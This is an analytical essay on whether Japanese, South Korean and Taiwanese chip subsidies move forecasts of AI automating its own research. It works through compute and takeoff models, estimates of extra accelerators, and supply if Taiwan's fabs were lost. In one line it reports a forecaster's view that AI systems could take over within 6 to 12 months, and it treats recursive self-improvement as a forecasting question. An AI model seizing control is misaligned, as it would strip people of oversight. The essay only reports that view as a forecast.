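Here Q is the existing stock of compute, H is the computing power a dollar buys without frictions, and g is the compute added in a year as a multiple of the stock. The parameter a sets how large the frictions are, and χ (chi) sets how steeply they rise. Epoch AI uses values of χ above 2. With a = 1 and χ = 3, adding as much compute as the world already has (g = 1) costs 2.3 times the frictionless price per unit. Adding twice as much (g = 2) costs 4.3 times the frictionless price per unit, so the total cost is 3.7 times as high as for g = 1.

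A user can represent a chip subsidy in GATE by lowering a. In this example, a 10% cut in a would let the money that bought two units of compute buy about 6% more. Epoch AI cites fab construction times of 1.6 to 2.2 years as a reason for steep costs, but money spent in the model buys compute immediately, so GATE cannot directly represent a fab that opens a year early. GATE also assumes that compute loses 30% of its value a year, so half of any addition is gone after about 2.3 years. A new fab therefore raises the supply of compute for longer than a one-off batch of chips, because it keeps producing replacements.

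The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind AI 2027, follows a single leading AI company. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes its model, which a reader's summary beneath the post reduces to a few equations. Slightly simplified, the main ones are:

effective compute = training compute × software efficiency

research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

growth rate of software efficiency = research effort ÷ (software efficiency)^β

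Research taste is skill at choosing and interpreting experiments. Experiment throughput depends on coding labour and on compute for experiments. The exponent β measures how much harder software becomes to improve as it gets better. Chips therefore matter for training the model, running the experiments and running the AI programmers.

The model's users enter the growth of compute as an input, and faster AI progress does not change it. The group expects growth to slow as chip production, investment and energy reach their limits. In *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, a set of notes for an earlier forecast, Lifland (2025) assumed that training compute would grow 4.5-fold a year through 2027, with the rate falling to 1.55-fold between 2028 and 2031. A user could enter faster growth to represent subsidised fabs but would have to calculate the new rates outside the model.

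When the group replaced its earlier model in December 2025, assuming slower growth in compute and staff delayed its median forecast date for a superhuman AI programmer by about a year. Treating experiment compute as a limit on research added about another year.

| Model | Treatment of chip supply | Setting a subsidy could change | Does AI speed up chip design? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2023 | Limited growth in world spending on chips | That growth limit | Yes |
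| GATE, 2025 | Costs that rise with the speed of expansion | Size and steepness of the costs | Yes, through research spending |
| AI Futures Project, 2025–26 | Outside forecast of one company's compute | None, except the forecast itself | No |

The models also have a mixed forecasting record. In 2023, Davidson's model gave 2040 as the year AI would match humans at nearly everything. Compute and software both improved faster than he had assumed, and updated inputs move the date to the late 2020s or early 2030s, according to the AI Futures Project's post. GATE's median settings give 2034.

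### The forecasts of November 2026

In August 2026, three members of the AI Futures Project forecast when a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. Daniel Kokotajlo's median was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Eli Lifland's was January 2030 (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). Less than three months later, the group expected a more capable system, a superhuman AI researcher, to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. Such a system would let a company replace all its human researchers and do better than a team of the world's best researchers working without AI.

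The main reason was an 11-week investigation of Anthropic by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR examined internal data and interviewed staff. It estimated that the combined benchmark score of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). Other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the extra speed by October 2026. That is about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, which matches the 1.7-fold speed-up from AI that the forecasters inferred.

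*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) then reran the model and kept only the simulations in which AI made progress 1.7 times as fast in November 2026. The median date for a superhuman AI researcher in those simulations was February 2027. The date was later when the simulations also had to show a speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026. Simpler extrapolations, most of which left out further acceleration from automation, gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

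The February date is less reliable than it looks. Even Kokotajlo's August forecast, the most aggressive of the three, put the chance of a speed-up this large below 4%. The filter therefore keeps a small, unusual set of simulations from a model that had just badly underestimated the speed-up. The extrapolations are separate evidence for 2027, but most of them also rely on data from Anthropic.

*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) records wide disagreement among other forecasters. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, and many others remain sceptical.

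The new evidence was about the speed of research, and the forecasts moved by a year or more without any news about chip supply. If the forecasts are right, AI will take over AI research before most of the subsidised fabs open, so those fabs can affect only what happens afterwards.

### Three feedback loops

Once AI does research, it can improve its own inputs in three ways, which Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion*, published by a research group in 2025, sets out:

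- Better software. AI finds more efficient ways to train and run models, and the improved models find more. The delay is the time needed to test an idea and train a new model, usually weeks to months.
- Better chip designs. AI designs a faster accelerator, which then trains a better AI. Manufacturing and packaging the new chip takes many months, on top of the time spent on design and testing. A cycle of one to two years is realistic today.
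- More chip factories. AI and robots help to build fabs and the machines inside them. This loop has the longest delay. The 1.6 to 2.2 years that Epoch AI cites cover construction alone, and TSMC's first Kumamoto fab took two and a half years from METI's approval to production.

Forethought expects AI to automate software research first and chip production last. It therefore distinguishes three kinds of explosion in AI ability. The first needs only a feedback loop in which AI improves its own software, the second also needs AI to improve chip designs, and the third also needs AI to increase chip production.

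Fab subsidies mainly affect chip production, the slowest feedback loop, because they pay for clean rooms and machines. Some state money, including Taiwan's spending on design software and part of Japan's research budget, reaches chip design sooner. Almost none of the state money improves the software that AI companies use to train their models.

The factory loop could still matter if the other two stall. A country with spare clean rooms, power lines and trained engineers in 2030 could use AI to expand faster than one that has to build from scratch. None of the three models measures the value of this preparation. The AI Futures Project leaves automated chip research and production out of its calculations, and Lifland raises his estimate of the chance of a takeoff within three years partly to account for them.

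### Can software carry a takeoff alone?

If software can keep improving itself on a fixed number of chips, AI could go far beyond human ability before a new fab is finished. If research soon runs short of compute for experiments, progress will depend on how many chips the world can make. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, express the disagreement in one equation:

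improvement in software = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

A is the quality of software, K is compute for research and L is research labour, both human and AI. The constant θ (theta) sets the overall pace. A lower φ (phi) means good ideas become harder to find as software improves, and λ (lambda) accounts for the effort wasted when many researchers work in parallel. The function F combines compute and labour, and its elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one can replace the other.

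Suppose F gives both inputs equal weight, and AI multiplies research labour by 100 while research compute stays the same. If σ is 2, research effort rises about 30-fold. If σ is 0.5, it almost doubles, and no amount of extra labour could more than double it. After this increase in labour, adding enough chips to double research compute would raise research effort by another 8% if σ is 2, but by almost 100% if σ is 0.5.

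When σ is above 1, software can improve explosively on fixed hardware if φ + λ is greater than 1, which earlier research suggests is possible. When σ is below 1, an explosion requires φ alone to be greater than 1. But if φ were that high, even a fixed number of human researchers could cause an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible.

The estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, is based on 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. It reflects how far the companies shifted from staff to compute as compute became cheaper relative to wages. They shifted a great deal, which gave a σ of 2.58 and implied that labour can easily replace compute.

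The other estimate used the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run instead of its raw compute. Frontier models had grown so fast that the cost of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even though each operation became cheaper. With this measure, σ was −0.10. A negative σ makes no economic sense, but this value is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more experiments.

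Neither estimate is strong evidence. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they set it at one-third of training compute for every company and year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption weakens the lower estimate more. That estimate controls for training compute, which leaves no independent variation in research compute, so the result depends on how staff numbers moved with wages and chip prices. The staff numbers also include people who do no research, and many of the wage figures come from job advertisements and similar sources.

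Later work has divided the problem more finely. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists human labour and three uses of compute (experiments, running AI researchers and training) as possible bottlenecks. More chips would ease all three compute shortages but not a shortage of people. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a formula for the most that unlimited compute could achieve while humans still do some of the work:

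maximum research capacity = human labour ÷ (1 − α)^(1 ÷ (1 − σ))

In this formula, α is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and σ, which must be below 1, measures how well one task can replace another. With σ at 0.5, the maximum is 4 times human labour when AI can do half the tasks and 100 times when it can do 90% of them. Until research is almost fully automated, extra chips for running AI researchers may therefore add less to research than a small increase in the share of tasks AI can do.

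Another test of the bottleneck is whether AI improves more slowly when compute grows more slowly. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) studied AI's time horizon, the length of tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take people. In their theory, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon. Within two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, they found the steady relationship between training compute and time horizon that the theory predicts. But the theory assumes that software progress depends on growing compute, so it rules out a software-only takeoff from the start.

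METR's investigation is evidence against such a strict link. METR concluded that faster growth in training compute could not explain why Anthropic's models had been improving more quickly since October 2025. That suggests better software and research can speed up progress on their own, at least for a year. However, METR studied only one company and removed the supporting evidence from the public version of its report. Compute for experiments and for running AI researchers may have grown faster, so the finding does not show that research could continue at this pace on a fixed number of chips.

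The AI Futures Project's model falls between the extremes. Its median setting corresponds to a σ of about 0.87, which makes compute and labour slight complements. With Lifland's December 2025 settings, 38% of simulations produced a takeoff in which better research taste alone made each doubling of research speed come faster than the one before. In the median simulation, each doubling took 20% longer than the one before, so a fast takeoff needed more compute or further gains in coding. The speed-up at Anthropic makes the settings that produce a fast takeoff more likely, because in this model those settings also tend to produce early automation.

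Chips matter on either view, because both experiments and the AIs doing research run on them. Once AI does nearly all the research, doubling the number of chips doubles both the AI workforce and the compute for experiments, so research effort doubles whatever σ is. The views differ on whether research can keep accelerating when the number of chips stops growing.

If labour can easily replace compute, the number of chips mainly determines where a takeoff starts, and software progress soon matters more than small differences in supply. If software efficiency doubled every three months, about 12 days of progress would match the effect of 10% more chips. A fab that opened two years into such a takeoff would hardly affect its speed. If experiments are the bottleneck, chip output limits progress throughout the takeoff, and a fab that opens in 2029 could still speed it up. The evidence so far suggests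 something in between, where software progress can outpace chip supply for a year or two but then needs more chips to keep accelerating.

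## How much computing power does the state money add, and how far does it move a forecast?

State support in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan will probably raise the world's output of AI accelerators by about 3% in 2030, with a plausible range from almost nothing to about 8%. With a 3% increase, any given level of computing power arrives about 20 days earlier than it would without the support. These estimates are original calculations that combine published figures with judgements, and all the steps are shown so that readers can replace any number they disagree with.

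For a logic fab, the calculation is:

extra accelerators per year = supported wafers per year × share new to the world × share used for AI × working dies per wafer ÷ dies per accelerator

Dividing the result by world output gives a percentage, and the growth rate of computing power turns that percentage into days.

### From Kumamoto's wafers to accelerators

The first phase of TSMC's second Kumamoto fab will process 6,000 wafers a month, or 72,000 a year. At 65 Rubin-sized dies per wafer and a 60% yield, each wafer gives 39 good dies. A full year of output would give 2.8 million good dies, enough for 1.4 million two-die accelerators, if every wafer went to AI and TSMC could get enough memory and packaging.

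Epoch AI does the same calculation in reverse to estimate how many wafers the chip designers use. It puts yields at advanced nodes at 50–85%, with large dies at the lower end. At those yields, Kumamoto would produce 1.2 million to 2 million accelerators a year. *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands* (Chen, 2026) reports that TSMC's packaging yields are above 98%, so packaging losses hardly change the result.

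The real number could be much lower. Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) calculated in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* that if TSMC moved a quarter of its 437,000 smartphone wafers at 3 nm to AI in 2026, it could make about 0.7 million more Rubins or 1.5 million more of Google's TPU v7 chips. That is roughly 6 Rubins or 14 TPUs per wafer. The Rubin figure is probably low because it allows for poorer yields and for the other 3 nm chips in a Rubin server, such as its general-purpose processor and network switches.

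World totals suggest a number in between. DIGITIMES's *2027年高階運算晶片封裝由台積電主導 日月光、艾克爾產能將擴增* (2026) forecasts shipments of 26 million high-end cloud accelerators in 2027. Global Semi Research expects TSMC's 3 nm capacity to rise from 200,000 to 250,000 wafers a month that year, and Chiam and colleagues expect AI to take 86% of the output. AI would then get about 2.3 million wafers, which works out to 11 accelerators per wafer. Some of those accelerators will use other process nodes, so 10 per wafer is a reasonable round figure. At that rate, Kumamoto's first phase supports about 720,000 accelerators a year instead of 1.4 million.

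This is modest compared with the supply of Google's chips. At 14 TPU v7s per wafer, Kumamoto could make about a million a year. Each performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as Nvidia's H100, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, so a year's output would equal about 2.3 million H100s. Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

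The dies also need memory and packaging. Epoch AI uses a standard footprint of 11 by 11 millimetres for an HBM stack, and about 500 dies of that size fit on a wafer. Assuming 65% of them end up in working stacks, one DRAM wafer gives 27 twelve-die stacks, enough for about 3.4 Rubins. DIGITIMES expects TSMC to package 85.8% of the 26 million accelerators. If TSMC's packaging lines run at 200,000 wafers a month in 2027, that is about nine accelerators per packaging wafer.

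| Type of wafer | Accelerators per wafer | Wafers a month to match 6,000 at Kumamoto |
|---|---|---|
| 3 nm logic | 19.5 | 6,000 |
| Packaging (CoWoS) | About 9 | About 13,000 |
| DRAM for HBM | About 3.4 | About 35,000 |

Every 3 nm wafer therefore needs nearly six DRAM wafers. Micron's newest subsidised project in Hiroshima, at 40,000 wafers a month, could supply memory for about 1.6 million accelerators a year if Micron used all of it for HBM. It would then make about as much memory as the other Japanese project's chips would need, although neither company has planned the two projects as a pair.

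World output of AI accelerators will be much larger by the time Kumamoto is running at full capacity. DIGITIMES's *Government policies drive China's chip autonomy* puts Chinese shipments at 2.12 million in 2026, or about 13% of the world total, which implies a total of 16 million. World output would then grow about 1.6-fold in 2027. It would reach 67 million in 2029 if it kept growing at that rate, or 41 million if growth slowed to 1.25-fold a year after 2027.

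On these figures, 1.4 million accelerators would be 2.1–3.5% of world output in 2029, and 720,000 would be 1.1–1.8%. Comparing wafers directly gives a similar share and requires no assumption about yield. TrendForce's *TSMC's 3nm Reportedly to Overtake 5nm as Top Revenue Node in 2H26* (2026) cites market estimates that TSMC's combined 2 nm and 3 nm capacity will exceed 400,000 wafers a month by 2028. Kumamoto's 6,000 wafers a month are about 1.5% of that.

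If 5–25% of the capacity in Kumamoto's first phase is a net addition to world capacity, it adds 70,000 to 350,000 accelerators a year. That is less than 1% of world output in 2029, even assuming a generous 19.5 accelerators per wafer.

### Rapidus, with the chance of failure included

Almost all of Rapidus's output, by contrast, would be new, but the company may never produce much. It might reach 30,000 wafers a month in 2032, the middle of the range that its funding could support. At that volume and a 40% yield, it could make 4.7 million two-die accelerators a year if every wafer went to AI.

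About a 35% chance of success seems reasonable, given the trouble with SRAM and the lack of large orders. That reduces the expected output to 1.6 million accelerators. If 78% of that output adds to world supply, the expected gain is 1.3 million accelerators, or 0.5–1.6% of world output in 2032, depending on how fast other companies grow.

The average combines two very different outcomes. In the more likely one, Rapidus fails to make AI chips in volume and adds nothing. If it succeeds, it adds about 3.6 million accelerators a year, ten times the most favourable estimate for Kumamoto's first phase. But these would arrive several years later, and AI chips could be a small share of Rapidus's output, since its first chips are for cars and robots.

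### From South Korean memory to accelerators

Converting South Korea's planned growth of about 15% a year in memory capacity into accelerators requires an estimate of current world HBM production. Chiam and colleagues estimate that a 25% fall in sales of phones, computers and other consumer devices would free 27.7 billion gigabits of DRAM in 2026, nearly 80% of that year's HBM demand. Total HBM demand is therefore about 35 billion gigabits, or 4.3 billion gigabytes, enough for 120 million stacks of the size used in Rubin, or 15 million accelerators with eight stacks each. This is close to the 16 million implied by DIGITIMES's figures, which is some reassurance that both are about right.

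South Korean companies make more than four-fifths of this HBM, or around 100 million stacks. If their HBM output grew 15% in a year, in line with the rest of their capacity, they would add 15 million stacks, enough for 1.9 million accelerators. If 5–20% of the investment would not have happened anywhere in the world without state support, that support would account for roughly 90,000 to 370,000 of the added accelerators. The effect would accumulate each year the expansion continued.

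The supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) depends more on how memory makers divide their wafers than on how many they have. HBM makes up about 9% of DRAM measured in bits but uses about a quarter of the wafers, because a gigabit of HBM takes three to four times as much wafer area as a gigabit of ordinary DRAM. Moving 1% of the world's DRAM wafers from ordinary memory to HBM would therefore increase HBM output by about 4%, as much as several years of South Korean subsidies would.

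In 2026 memory makers had little financial reason to choose HBM over ordinary DRAM. Chiam and colleagues found that profit margins on ordinary DRAM had risen close to or above those on HBM, because the companies had agreed HBM prices earlier. They expect that AI companies will have to offer more for HBM in the 2027 price negotiations. South Korea's tax credit is the same for every memory line, so it doesn't change this choice.

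### Turning a percentage into days

If supply grows by a factor g each year and state support raises it by a fraction x, a given level of supply arrives earlier by:

time gained = ln(1 + x) ÷ ln(g) years

The formula gives the time normal growth would have taken to produce the same increase. A 5% increase takes 16 days if supply triples every year and 80 days if it grows by a quarter a year, so the same fab saves more time in a slow-growing industry.

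| What is growing | Growth factor per year | Days gained from 1% more | Days gained from 5% more |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC's 3 nm wafer capacity, 2027 | 1.25 | 16 | 80 |
| Wafer capacity and better chips together | 1.7 | 7 | 34 |
| Computing power of AI chips sold, since 2024 | 2.5 | 4 | 19 |
| World stock of AI compute, 2025 | 3 | 3 | 16 |
| Capacity to run AI agents, latest year | 4.6 | 2 | 12 |
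| Software that doubles in efficiency every three months | 16 | 1 | 6 |

Epoch AI published the figure for AI agents in November 2026. The figure combines a chip's speed, its memory and its links to other chips. It grew far faster than raw computing power, which rose 2.6-fold over the same year.

The right growth rate depends on what limits supply. Part of the 2.5-fold growth since 2024 came from AI companies outbidding phone makers for wafers. According to Chiam and colleagues, AI will take just under 60% of TSMC's 3 nm output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. If total capacity also grows 1.25-fold in 2027, the wafers available for AI grow about 1.8-fold. A shift that large can hardly happen again, because once AI has 86% of the wafers, taking the rest would increase its supply by only 16%.

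After that, growth in accelerators at a given node has to come from new fabs and better chips. New fabs would contribute a factor of about 1.25 a year at the rate planned for 2027. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) puts the improvement in performance per chip at about 1.6-fold a year since 2015, but designers achieved some of that by putting more silicon into each chip, which uses more wafers. AI 2027 assumed that chip efficiency improves 1.35-fold a year, which fits better when wafers are scarce. Multiplying 1.25 by 1.35 gives growth of about 1.7-fold a year.

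The formula applies to annual output, and the stock of installed chips takes longer to respond. When annual output grows 1.7-fold each year, about 41% of all the chips ever made are less than a year old, and 65% are less than two. If new fabs raise output by 3%, the stock is 1.2% larger after one year and 2% larger after two. Installed computing power is then 8 days ahead of where it would have been without them after the first year and 13 days ahead after the second, compared with 20 days for annual output.

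A permanent rise in the growth rate moves a forecast further ahead each year, while a one-off gain moves it by a fixed amount. Suppose wafer capacity grows 1.25-fold a year. A one-time increase of 5% puts the world 80 days ahead. If the growth factor instead rises from 1.25 to 1.275, the lead is only 60 days after two years but 149 days after five. A single subsidised fab is a one-off gain. Training more engineers, building power lines ahead of demand or persuading machine makers to expand could raise the growth rate for as long as the extra ability to build fabs lasts.

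### Low, middle and high cases for 2030

The table below applies these steps to 2030, the first year when most of the supported fabs could be producing in volume. It assumes that world capacity at 2 nm and 3 nm reaches 550,000 wafers a month by then. Taiwan's figures assume that TSMC adds 200,000 wafers a month there between 2027 and 2030, and that 0%, 5% or 10% of this increase depends on state support.

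| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra wafers a month: Kumamoto | 300 | 1,500 | 3,750 |
| Extra wafers a month: Rapidus | 200 | 1,800 | 11,400 |
| Extra wafers a month: Taiwan | 0 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Increase in logic supply | 0.1% | 2.5% | 6.8% |
| Increase in HBM supply | 1.0% | 4.8% | 8.4% |
| Chance that logic limits output | 20% | 40% | 50% |
| Chance that HBM limits output | 20% | 40% | 50% |
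| **Expected increase in accelerators** | **0.2%** | **2.9%** | **7.6%** |
| Annual growth in computing power | 2.5× | 1.7× | 1.5× |
| **Time gained** | **1 day** | **20 days** | **66 days** |

The three cases assume a capacity at Kumamoto of 6,000, 10,000 and 15,000 wafers a month, of which 5%, 15% and 25% is new to the world. They assume that Rapidus will have a capacity of 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 wafers a month by 2030, and a 15%, 35% and 60% chance of making AI chips in volume. They also reduce Rapidus's output for poor yields by half, by a third and not at all, and count 60%, 78% and 95% of the remaining output as new to the world.

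The HBM row assumes that South Korea stays on course to double its capacity and makes 80% of the world's HBM. State support accounts for 5%, 12.5% or 20% of the expansion, depending on the case. In the low case, memory makers also use only half the usual share of the extra wafers for HBM. Micron's expansion in Hiroshima adds between 0.1% and 1% to world HBM supply.

The table weights each increase in supply by the chance that the part is the scarcest. In the middle case, logic supply rises by 2.5% and HBM supply by 4.8%, and each has a 40% chance of being the scarcest part, so the expected gain in computing power is 2.9%. The remaining 20% is the chance that packaging, electricity or demand limits output, in which case the supported fabs add no computing power. Packaging accounts for only a small part of this 20%. Chiam and colleagues argue that TSMC plans its packaging capacity to match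 its wafer supply and that other companies, such as Amkor and Intel, can package accelerators too. Electricity is the greater risk, since accelerators without a grid connection sit unused in warehouses.

If the world makes about 51 million accelerators in 2030, the middle case adds about 1.5 million. Three-quarters of the extra logic wafers come from Taiwan, even though it gives its chipmakers very little cash, because even a small effect on TSMC's expansion at home adds more wafers than a large effect on one fab in Kumamoto. But the Taiwan figure is one of the weakest in the table, because nobody has measured how much the state's help with land, water and power speeds up TSMC's construction.

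The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the rest at their middle values.

| Input | Range tested | Time gained, days |
|---|---|---|
| Annual growth in computing power | 2.5× to 1.25× | 11–47 |
| Share of South Korean expansion due to the state | 5–20% | 12–28 |
| Chance that logic or HBM limits output | 20% each to 50% each | 10–25 |
| Share of Taiwanese expansion due to the state | 0–10% | 15–25 |
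| Rapidus in 2030 | Failure, or 20,000 wafers a month at a 60% yield | 19–27 |
| Kumamoto's capacity and share new to the world | Low to high case | 19–21 |

The forecast depends most on the growth rate, which is unrelated to subsidies. Among the policy inputs, South Korea's influence on its memory makers has the largest effect. The details of the Kumamoto grant, which has drawn far more attention, shift the forecast by about two days.

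All of these effects are too small to detect in the data. Most of the ranges that Epoch AI gives for its chip counts extend a factor of about 1.5 above and below the central figure. An increase of 3% would be much smaller than that uncertainty, so even in 2031 nobody will be able to check this estimate by counting accelerators.

### When the fabs open and when AI research may be automated

The table compares the dates of the first finished accelerators with the AI Futures Project's November forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and with a much later date.

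| Supported capacity | First accelerators that use it | If research is automated in mid-2027 | If research is automated in early 2032 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micron's new Hiroshima cleanroom | Around 2029 | About 2 years too late | About 3 years before |
| TSMC's second Kumamoto fab | Second half of 2029 | More than 2 years too late | More than 2 years before |
| Rapidus's AI chips | Around 2030 | About 3 years too late | About 2 years before |
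| South Korea's southwestern fabs | Early 2030s | 4 years or more too late | Around the same time or later |

If AI research becomes fully automated in mid-2027 and AI far surpasses human ability within a year, the takeoff will be over before any of these fabs opens. The only state support that could matter would be what has already reached existing sites, such as Micron's earlier grants, South Korea's tax credit and Taiwan's help with land and power. Even that would matter far less than the companies' normal expansion.

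The subsidies would have more effect in a slower takeoff. Suppose research is automated in 2027, but a shortage of computing power for experiments stretches the takeoff until 2032. The supported fabs would then provide about 3% more accelerators during the takeoff's last two years. If progress were proportional to computing power, this would shorten those two years by about 20 days. The effect would be smaller if better software could make up for scarce chips.

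The fabs matter most if automation arrives later than forecast. If it arrived in 2032, most of the supported capacity would have been running for years and would have added to the chips that train the first automated researchers. In the AI Futures Project's model, the length of the tasks that AI can complete determines how much effective compute automated coding requires. Both more chips and better software help reach that threshold sooner. If computing power grew 1.7-fold a year and software efficiency tripled, effective compute would grow about fivefold a year, and 2.9% more chips would bring automated coding forward by only 6 days. The gain would be somewhat larger if the extra chips also sped up software research.

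Forecasters revise their dates by much more than the subsidies would shift them. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months, about 25 times the shift in the middle case. A forecaster who left the subsidies out of a model would lose very little accuracy.

### Is the estimate too high or too low?

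A critic could argue that 20 days is too long because takeoff depends on a few leading companies, not the whole world. Epoch AI found that these companies use only a minority of the world's AI compute. A company that increases its share of the total from 20% to 21% gets 5% more computing power without any new fabs, which is more than all three governments add in the middle case. If the leading companies can get the compute they need from other buyers, world supply hardly affects them.

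This objection is strong for the next year or two but weakens later, because the leaders cannot keep increasing their share. More supply also lowers prices, so a company with a fixed budget gets some of the benefit even while it is small. By 2030, when the supported fabs are running, the objection probably reduces the estimate by less than half.

The opposite criticism is that the calculation treats state support as a series of one-off additions and misses its effect on growth. South Korea is trying to speed up its memory makers' expansion for years, with new power lines, pipelines and sites that later fabs can share. Suppose their capacity would have grown 12% a year without state support and grows 15% with it. After five years, it would be 14% larger than without the support. World HBM supply would be about 11% larger, and if memory were the limit on AI chip supply throughout, the time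 gained would be 74 days.

That result requires the state to cause about a quarter of South Korea's expansion, slightly more than the top of the range for memory fabs, and memory to remain the scarcest part for five years. High memory prices make it plausible that memory will remain the scarcest part for the next two years, but they also make it less likely that the state is causing that much of the expansion, because Samsung and SK hynix have strong reasons to expand without state money. A gain of more than two months is possible, but only if the memory shortage outlasts the companies' own expansion.

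## Would AI chip supply survive the loss of Taiwan's fabs?

If a blockade or war stopped Taiwan's fabs in 2027, the rest of the world could probably make only about 7% of the AI accelerators planned for that year. By 2030 the share could reach about 15%, mostly because of new fabs and packaging plants in the United States. Japan's grant to TSMC looks more useful in this situation than in a normal year, and South Korea's support for memory looks less useful.

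### The case for insurance

Supporters of chip subsidies argue that a fab outside Taiwan can be worth paying for even if it adds nothing to world output in normal years. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on AI and national security, recommends domestic chip production for this reason. It warns that an invasion of Taiwan would hurt AI development in the West much more than in China, which is building its own supply chain.

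Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, explains why market prices understate the danger. Packaging makes up about 15% of an accelerator's component cost, so doubling its price would raise that cost by only about 15%, but losing packaging would stop production. Akimitsu measures concentration by adding up the squares of companies' percentage market shares, so a monopoly would score 10,000. Advanced packaging scores 8,100 because one company has about 90% of the market, while high-bandwidth memory (HBM) scores 4,174 and cloud computing 1,410.

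A grant that moves chip capacity from Taiwan to Japan adds nothing to world supply, but it does increase the supply that would survive a blockade of Taiwan. By the earlier estimates, 5–25% of the second Kumamoto fab's capacity is new to the world, while 70–95% is new to Japan. The higher range applies here if TSMC would otherwise have built the capacity in Taiwan. Taiwan's support for TSMC at home does not add to the supply that would survive a blockade.

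Fabs outside Taiwan matter most as insurance against long stoppages. TSMC had more than 70% of its machines in Taiwan running again within ten hours of a magnitude 7.2 earthquake in April 2024, but a blockade could last for months.

### Logic fabs outside Taiwan

These are rough estimates of capacity at 3 nm and below. The Taiwan figure for 2027 is the sum of the 210,000 wafers a month expected at 3 nm in press reports and an assumed 90,000 at 2 nm. The figures for other sites are judgements based on construction schedules.

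| Wafers per month, 3 nm and below | Mid-2027 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC in Taiwan | 300,000 | 450,000 |
| TSMC in Arizona | 0 | 40,000 |
| Intel and Samsung in the United States | 20,000 | 30,000 |
| Samsung in South Korea | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| TSMC in Kumamoto | 0 | 10,000 |
| Rapidus | 0 | 0–10,000 |
| **Share outside Taiwan** | **12%** | **18–20%** |

Published forecasts are higher. TrendForce expects the United States to have about 28% of advanced capacity in 2030 and Taiwan 55%, according to SemiMedia's *Global chip capacity shifts as U.S. advanced node share seen reaching 28%* (2025). But TrendForce's definition of advanced includes processes as old as 16 nm, which are of little use for an accelerator's main dies. IDC (2024), another research firm, expected Japan to have 9% of leading-edge capacity by 2030, or about 50,000 wafers a month on the totals above. That now looks unlikely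 given Kumamoto's small first phase and the delays at Rapidus.

TSMC's first fab in Arizona is increasing its output of 4 nm chips and contributing to profits, as Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*. TSMC planned to start installing machines in the second Arizona fab in late 2026 and in the third in September 2027.

Chip designers could not immediately use all the surviving capacity. Intel and Samsung both had 2 nm-class products on the market in early 2026, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026), but a chip designed for TSMC's process must be redesigned before either company can make it. Even in an emergency, that would probably take more than a year. Until then, designers would depend on TSMC's foreign fabs. In mid-2027, those fabs would supply perhaps 25,000 wafers a month at 4 nm from Arizona, suitable for Nvidia's Blackwell,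 the generation before Rubin. In 2030, they would also supply about 50,000 a month at 3 nm and below, a fifth of them from Kumamoto.

### Memory without packaging

A packaging plant must join logic dies and HBM before a data centre can use them, and TSMC has been sending wafers from Arizona to Taiwan for this step. ASE, a Taiwanese company, and Amkor, an American one with large plants in South Korea, will package most of the 3.7 million high-end accelerators that DIGITIMES expects TSMC to leave to others in 2027. If plants outside Taiwan handle half of these, they could package about 1.8 million accelerators a year, or 7% of the world total. At ten accelerators per wafer, Arizona could supply logic dies for 3 million, so more than a third of its dies would go unpackaged.

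Packaging outside Taiwan is growing. In June 2026 TSMC and Amkor signed a ten-year agreement to expand packaging in Arizona, according to *Amkor alone cheers 10-year TSMC packaging deal in Arizona* (Chen, 2026). For the 2030 column below, we assume that this agreement and TSMC's own packaging plants in Arizona raise the share of packaging done outside Taiwan to 15%.

| Share of normal accelerator output that each part could support | 2027 | 2030 |
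|---|---|---|
| Logic dies from TSMC's foreign fabs | 12% | 16% |
| Packaging outside Taiwan | 7% | 15% |
| HBM | 40% or more | 40% or more |
| **Accelerators** | **7%** | **15%** |

These are optimistic figures, because they give every surviving wafer to AI. Phone makers, carmakers and armed forces would want some of them too.

HBM would be plentiful by comparison, but it also depends on Taiwan. TSMC makes the base dies for SK hynix's HBM4, so a long blockade would stop HBM4 production at SK hynix once its stock of dies ran out. Samsung makes its own base dies, and its output plus Micron's production outside Taiwan should provide at least 40% of normal HBM supply, far more than the surviving packaging plants could use. More memory fabs in South Korea would therefore add no accelerators during a blockade.

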